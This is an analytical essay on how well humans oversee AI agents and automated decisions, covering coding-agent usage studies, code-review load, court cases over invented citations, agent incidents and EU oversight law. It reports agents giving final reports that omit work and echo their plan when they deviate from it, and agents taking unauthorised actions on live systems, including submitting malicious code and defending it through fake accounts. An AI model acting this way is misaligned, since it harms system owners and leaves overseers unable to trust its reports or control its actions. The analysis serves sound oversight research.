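Approval rates also leave out people who no longer answer requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let nearly anything run. A user who used to approve every request without reading it disappears from the approval rate once she bypasses the checks or writes a rule that broad.

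### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision differs between new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

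Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. Instead of approving each action, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic calls this "some form of active monitoring".

The rise in auto-approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code starts with approvals switched on, as Anthropic points out, so people who dislike them will eventually change the setting whatever they think of the agent. The most experienced users were also unusually enthusiastic, and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

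More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are watching more closely either. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it. Suppose a new user gets three requests per turn and refuses 3% of them, so she refuses at least one in about 9% of turns. If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she steps in during about 13% of them. If she later switches to auto-approve and interrupts 9% of turns, she interrupts nearly twice as often but steps in during fewer turns overall, 9% instead of 13%.

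Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

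Anthropic also looked at agents that other firms build on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because nobody can approve every step of a very long task, or because these tasks come from experienced users, who delegate more.

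These percentages are rough. Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's staff found in a sample that it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work, so some actions that appear unsupervised may be checked later. All the data come from one provider, whose agents mostly write software, which people can test more easily than legal or medical work.

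### Pushback in open-source projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent, public collection of logs from real sessions with coding agents. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 software repositories whose developers agreed to have their work recorded. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the comparisons with Anthropic's study cover only those.

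The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns. Far more often, they let the agent finish and then pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and either interrupted or pushed back on about half.

In this study, Claude stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The two studies had different groups of users and may have counted questions differently. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that an agent will ask for help when it needs it.

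Users who push back often may still miss errors that are hard to see. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. She could see that fault by using the software, which usually wouldn't reveal a security hole.

Users pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent had written, but commits introduced vulnerabilities at a much higher rate when the agent had written nearly all of it. Baumann and colleagues ran a program that flags likely vulnerabilities on the code before and after each commit, which is a saved set of changes. Commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, 0.15 where person and agent shared the writing, and 0.12 where the person wrote everything. This shows that how often users correct an agent is a poor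 guide to how many vulnerabilities end up in the code. It doesn't prove that people checked the agent's code less carefully, because the projects may have differed in other ways.

Developers also kept more of the agent's work when it wrote nearly all the code, committing 65% of the lines it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate may mean the agent did better work or the developers examined it less.

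The collection probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because a session leaves no record if the developer abandons all its output. The developers are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the recording software. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to identify which messages were pushback, and they warn against taking its labels at face value.

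A larger analysis, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), covers 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of the same collection. Most of the failures it identified wasted users' effort and reduced their trust but did no damage, and most of the visible resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user. This suggests that users do a good deal of the repair work. The analysis can't show how many failures went unnoticed, because an error that neither the user nor the agent mentions is hard to find in a transcript.

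### What developers say they check

Interviews can reveal some things that logs don't record, such as what people read before they click. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft. Nearly all used agents several times a week for work.

Users did much of their supervision before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, split large jobs into small ones and argued with the agent over its plan. An approval log would show little of this. A developer who has confined an agent to one small function may reasonably approve its next 20 actions without much thought.

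The participants rarely watched the agent work. Most didn't try to follow its reasoning, and those who looked usually just glanced at it or noticed that it was taking unusually long. The researchers suggest that the tasks were too small to need closer watching. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong didn't fix the problem, so she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

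These accounts fit poorly with the idea that users who stop approving steps start monitoring them instead. However, the interviews took place before Anthropic collected its data, and a sample of 17 people is too small to show how common a habit is. Developers who give agents longer tasks may watch them more closely.

Developers did most of their checking at the end, and how closely they checked depended on what was at stake. One working on a large existing system said, "I read every single line." Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Reviewing was tiring partly because an agent asked to fix one fault might change something elsewhere, so developers felt they had to reread everything after every correction.

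To save time, the developers took shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, as the laboratory participants had done with silent defects. They skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent, even though they were then least able to find its mistakes. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but this check is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

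Developers also treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. One said that he looked at the plan and the result: "I don't care what it does in between." The logs suggest that many people give plans this kind of attention. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the step in which Claude Code finishes planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. (Some of those interruptions may simply be rejections of the plan.)

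Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tested whether users can rely on an agent's account of its work. In 5,851 sessions from the first release of the same collection, they compared what the agent planned, what it did and what its final message reported. The final message mentioned only about one action in eleven. A language model trying to reconstruct the types of action from that message alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

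Reports can reasonably leave things out, since sessions averaged about 65 tool calls and readers don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. But reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader can't use coverage to tell which sessions are likely to need it.

Agents' reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work but, more worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended towards the plan. A developer who checks the final message against the approved plan may therefore be most misled when the agent has strayed furthest. This finding covers only the 2,327 sessions with a usable plan, log and report. A program extracted the plans, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the planned steps weren't stated in the text.

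Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how many of the agents' claims were false, because their automatic judge failed validation. It marked 66 of 99 claims as supported by the logs, while a person who read the same logs found support for 36. A firm that used a similar model to audit its agents' reports could easily accept claims that the logs don't support.

### Monitoring or disengagement?

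Anthropic sees experienced users developing a better way to supervise, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to agents, saying that supervising them tires people and erodes the skill they need to step in. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, developers train agents on those approvals, and later agents produce more of both.

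Neither side wants people to approve every action, and Anthropic itself wrote in August 2026 that many users probably click through permission requests by reflex. The two sides disagree about how well people supervise agents once they stop approving each action.

Heavy delegation doesn't by itself show whether users supervise agents well or poorly. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. A later study by Anthropic found that people with more expertise in a subject got more work from Claude per instruction and succeeded somewhat more often, which suggests that long unsupervised stretches aren't necessarily a sign of carelessness. But that study accepted passing tests or committed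 code as evidence of success, and code can pass tests and be committed with a defect nobody has noticed.

Mitchell and colleagues have reasonable evidence that heavy use of automation can reduce vigilance and skill, but most of it comes from other kinds of work. The interview study supports their claim about shortcuts, but it isn't independent evidence, because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. It also doesn't show that vigilance or skill declines over time, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent. This difference makes supervision harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

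Anthropic could also be right about an attentive minority of users, and Mitchell and colleagues about the rest. For example, if a tenth of experienced users interrupted half of their turns and the rest interrupted 4%, the average would be close to 9%. Publishing how interruption rates vary between users, as well as the average, would be an easy first step toward finding out.

To decide between the two accounts, researchers need to measure what share of an agent's bad actions the same users stop as they gain experience. If Anthropic is right, users on auto-approve should stop at least as large a share as they did when they approved each step, and they should interrupt soon after the agent goes wrong. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the share should fall over months of use, even when the errors are no harder to see.

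A provider could test this by planting harmless errors at random moments in the work of users who had agreed to take part, and randomly assigning some of them to approve each step. The errors would have to be rare, as in ordinary work, but the study wouldn't have to be large. With about 130 planted errors in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group caught 14% of them and the other caught 28%. If people caught more after a night's rest, fatigue would be the more likely problem. To look for a loss of skill, the provider could repeatedly test how well users review code without an agent over a year, and compare them with people who had not yet started using agents.

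Researchers could run an easier but weaker test on existing logs by looking for changes that developers later reversed and counting how often the user had tried to stop the agent at the time. The test would miss errors that nobody found, which are the ones on which the two accounts differ most.

The February figures are becoming less useful as a baseline because users now get fewer chances to approve anything. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says its automatic-review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. People who work this way supervise mainly by agreeing the plan, watching if they choose to, and reviewing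 the result, so a new study would have to plant its errors at those stages.

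## Does review inside organisations catch agents' mistakes?

Other people often check an agent's work after the user who started it. In many software firms a second developer reviews each change, a lawyer can have a colleague read a brief before filing it, and a consultancy's senior staff can check a report before the client sees it. A careful second reader could catch mistakes missed by a user who approves nearly everything. The published studies measure how often this review happens, but provide little evidence on what share of the mistakes it catches.

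### Twice the code per developer

A pull request is a proposal to change shared code. The author submits the altered lines, and a colleague can comment on them, ask for revisions, approve them or reject them. Merging the request makes the change part of the product. If the change turns out to be bad, somebody can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. (AI probably didn't cause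 the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate of its effect is a factor of about 1.5.)

Reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

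For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The approximate counts below reflect this growth, which the percentages do not show.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but one with twice as many pull requests has less time for each unless she spends more of her week reviewing.

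Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, drew about 9% more human comments, and were no less likely to get a human review. This suggests that human review declined because reviewers ran short of time rather than because they trusted AI-written code more.

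The delays eventually shrank, mostly because more work bypassed the queue for human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at the worst point, and more than about 73 hours in 2026.

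### What a revert rate misses

The company's merge rate stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate can't show that less human review did no harm, because review is supposed to control what gets merged, and lenient reviewers would let bad code through.

The revert rate is more informative, but it depends on three things. Let *q* be the share of pull requests with a serious defect, *n* the share of those defects that somebody notices after merging, and *v* the share of noticed defects that developers deal with by reverting the change instead of patching it. The revert rate is then

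*q* · *n* · *v*.

Suppose 4% of pull requests have a serious defect, people notice half of these defects, and they revert half of those they notice. The revert rate is 1%. Now suppose the share with defects doubles to 8%, but people notice only a quarter of them, perhaps because fewer people know the code, and still revert half of those they notice. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of pull requests with an unnoticed defect has risen from 2% to 6%. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with unnoticed defects is more than nine times as high. We don't know whether something like this happened at the company. The AI reviewers may have caught defects that people would have missed, but researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers.

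He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. They estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers wrote 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code or overdue repairs to old code. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The similar increases suggest that these developers were mostly doing more work overall.

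This check is better than the revert rate, but it misses fixes by anyone else and fixes made more than two weeks later. It also doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same lines of code. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse and that they can't rule out slower damage, which seems right.

### Review elsewhere

Other reviewers describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, warns that the extra load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped review. The developers also found AI useful for drafting comments, understanding a change and deciding where to look first. At least one company, StrongDM, has abandoned human review on principle and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

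In open-source projects, the decline in review seems to be concentrated among a few contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows signs of heavy automation, the rate has dropped from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Even at the start of that period, their work got less review than other people's.

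These rates depend heavily on what counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review agents' pull requests, counts any pull request without comments as unreviewed, because its data don't show whether someone approved it without commenting or nobody reviewed it. Under that rule, the unreviewed share at the company with the doubling mandate would have been 79% instead of 32%.

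Whether reviewers find the defects is harder to study. *AIDev* (2026), which describes a large public collection of agents' pull requests, lists as open questions how often these pull requests introduce vulnerabilities and which of them survive without a revert or an urgent fix. Researchers have begun to use the collection. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), for example, sorts review comments into themes such as security, testing and style. Because comments record only what reviewers noticed, researchers also need an independent list of the defects to find out what reviewers missed. A vulnerability scanner like the one used on the public logs of coding sessions could supply part of that list.

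### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' mistakes are more visible than programmers' because an opponent has a reason to look for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited at least six judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the other side and the court challenged the citations. The lawyers at first stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had failed to ensure that their filings were accurate and partly because they had kept defending the citations instead of correcting the record.

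The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor. That is an increase of about five a day, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

These cases prove that people file invented citations, but they can't be used to calculate how often review fails. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so he leaves out invented citations that a colleague removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. Some of the parties had no lawyer, so their filings didn't go through a law firm's review.

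Suppose courts notice half of the filings with invented material, so that the true number is about 4,400. That would be about 4.4% of all court filings made with AI if there have been 100,000, but 0.04% if there have been 10 million. Nobody has counted the filings made with AI, so we can't choose between these figures. The growth of the database is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect wider use of AI, less careful lawyers or more suspicious judges.

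UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up sources before answering. This suggests that lawyers have many errors to catch, but doesn't show how many they catch.

The database probably also over-represents the mistakes that are easiest to prove. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read a real case to check whether it supports the argument it's cited for. So a court that catches every invented case may still miss many misleading descriptions of real ones.

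When a lawyer doesn't check an AI-assisted brief, other people have to. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned that errors in these briefs waste the time and money of both the court and the other side. In another case, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. A lawyer who thinks he'll probably escape a penalty of that size has little financial reason to spend hours checking citations, though he also risks his reputation.

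### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Neither Deloitte's staff nor the department had removed these errors.

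An outsider noticed the errors. According to emails later released by the department, DEWR, a journalist told it that a welfare academic had found a significant number of errors, and an official asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. A letter from Australia's Department of Finance records that the *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, which was seven weeks after the date on the report. An academic who knows the field has an advantage in spotting false citations, because she may recognise that a colleague never wrote the paper cited under his name.

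Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". If so, the case shows that a firm can have a review process and not use it, but not how well the process works when people follow it. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

Cases like these don't show whether internal review usually fails, because errors reach the newspapers only after internal reviewers have missed them. When a colleague spots an invented paper in a draft and deletes it, the public never hears about it. Outsiders would therefore get most of the credit in public cases even if firms caught 99% of their mistakes.

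### How agent incidents came to light

An agent that acts on other people's systems can make mistakes that its operator has no reason to review. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this out when it reviewed its models' past activity after its agents had attacked other platforms in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

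OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this date in a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until four weeks later, when it sent an email on 10 September to an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

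Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have found the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government described the impact as low. The low impact may be one reason nobody noticed, since people have little cause to look at the logs when an incident interrupts no service and deletes no data.

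Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem within days. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July and that staff stopped all the runs within an hour. This was general monitoring of AISI's systems. Monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran might have flagged the behaviour sooner, but AISI had none.

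In the most serious case, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source program. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and rejecting the code, and mentions a member of the public who tested it. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who had no role in the project and was looking for open-source work to put on his résumé. When he posted a warning, two of the agent's accounts replied that the code was fine.

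SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. A count of opinions in the discussion would have shown two reviewers in favour and one against. The project also had some luck, because nobody had asked Demir to review anything. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

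The known delays probably understate how long agent incidents go unnoticed, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Any other incident from June that it finds now will have taken it longer to discover than the Medicare breach did.

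## Do legal requirements for human oversight produce real checks?

A firm can have a review process and not follow it, as Deloitte did. Legislators have tried to make oversight more dependable by requiring it. The main European rules set out what an overseer must be able to do, but not what share of a system's errors she must catch.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in recruitment and lending but probably not an agent that enters supplier invoices. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

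Under the European Commission's text of the article, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since students in Skitka's flight simulations who had learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid than other students did, but missed just as many events that it failed to announce.

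In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but deployers decide how many cases each overseer handles and what happens to overseers who delay the work. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list overseers' duties but include little about whether overseers can realistically perform them.

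The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each independently misses half of the false matches, together they miss only a quarter, but they will miss more if both trust the same program. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in policing and border control, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

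None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments passed in 2026, postponed them. The copy of Article 14 published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers products already under EU safety law. There is no enforcement record to study yet, so the evidence has to come from older rules and from experiments.

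### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. With some exceptions, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This protection depends on whether a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates how a provider designs a system.

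An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". European guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require more than "a token gesture". But the consultation notes that nobody has fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. California's September 2026 law against AI-only firing decisions raises the same question of how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer AI-only.

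Some guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automatic. This sign could be misleading for the same reason that the accounts clerk's override rate was ambiguous. An official who corrects every error of a program that is rarely wrong will still agree with it nearly all the time.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities people mostly don't show. London police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended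 releasing defendants, and were often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same risk score.

Green also objects that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion doesn't show that it was.

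Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that human oversight of an algorithm can improve efficiency and fairness. It notes that people may have information the algorithm lacks, which also seemed to be the Lahore doctors' advantage. So oversight can work, but legislators can't assume it will work in every office a general rule covers.

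Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His critique therefore applies less directly to the parts of Article 14 about monitoring a system over time and stopping it.

### Polish clerks who rarely overrode

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program calculated a score from 24 items of information, some of them from an interview. For example, the clerk had to choose one of 22 set answers to describe a person's main obstacle to finding work. The clerk could then accept or reject the resulting profile.

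According to statistics cited by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which was for those with the most serious difficulties. In practice, job centres had little to offer the third group. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, people also had no right to appeal against their profile, which left the clerk as the main safeguard. Early figures indicate that clerks overrode the program in just under 1 in 100 cases.

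That rate isn't reassuring, because staff don't seem to have thought the profiles were nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Under those pressures, a clerk with no automation bias may still approve a profile she thinks is wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, likewise argues that research has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the policies, organisations, professional norms and technology that shape what caseworkers do.

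The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence, since they could change the profile without an override by choosing a different one of the 22 answers. In many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment.

Other institutions eventually stopped the program. The state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, for example against single mothers and disabled people. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the program used. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019.

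### Professionals who overrode often

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on a much larger scale than most experiments, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 528 members of the public first played job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to return to somebody who had lent them money. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

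The researchers built two kinds of AI model to grade the applicants. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models left out both. The researchers told professionals which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Gender of chosen applicants | Nationality of chosen applicants |
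|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair and generic models about equally, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic advice still turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

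The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although the professionals did weaken the generic model's bias towards men without removing it. An employer who automatically hired whoever the model preferred would presumably have favoured men much more. The professionals also added biases of their own, as Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

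The payment scheme may partly explain why professionals accepted discriminatory advice. They were paid for picking good performers, and the generic models appeared more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%, though the researchers had no separate data to check this). The same conflict between performance and fairness exists in real firms. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

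Polish clerks overrode the program in fewer than 1% of cases, while these professionals went against clear advice about 45% of the time. Neither rate shows whether they overrode the right decisions.

### Blame without control

Green's remaining objection is that oversight policies move blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

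Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the detective hadn't chosen to buy the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

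Detroit is an imperfect example because, as Green accepts, the investigators could have checked the match more thoroughly. The Polish clerks had less control. They were formally responsible for each profile but had little time to assess it, and they feared the consequences of a disputed override. If a clerk expects more trouble for overriding a system than for agreeing with it, making her responsible for the decision gives her a reason to agree.

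### What the duty can achieve anyway

Defenders of the oversight duty can accept that overseers miss most errors and still think the duty worthwhile. *Better Together*, a legal article on the AI Act (not the child-protection study with almost the same title), links human oversight to fairness, understood partly as accountability and empathy. If a named official has to answer for a decision, a claimant can question that official, and a court can hold them to account. This may reassure the claimant, and it can also change the outcome, provided the official has the power to reverse the decision.

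A right to contest a decision also reduces the need for vigilance, because the person affected looks for errors herself. If an AI misreads a job applicant's CV and misses her nursing degree, she can point out the mistake, so the recruiter doesn't have to find it unaided. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. That is a serious limit, but Poland's profiling system offered no appeal, so its failure is weaker evidence against laws that combine oversight with a right to contest.

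The duty also gives providers a reason to build systems that people can interrupt. Being able to stop a system is useful even to people who couldn't spot a fault by watching it, because the warning can come from elsewhere. When security monitoring flagged unusual traffic from agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing, staff stopped every run within an hour.

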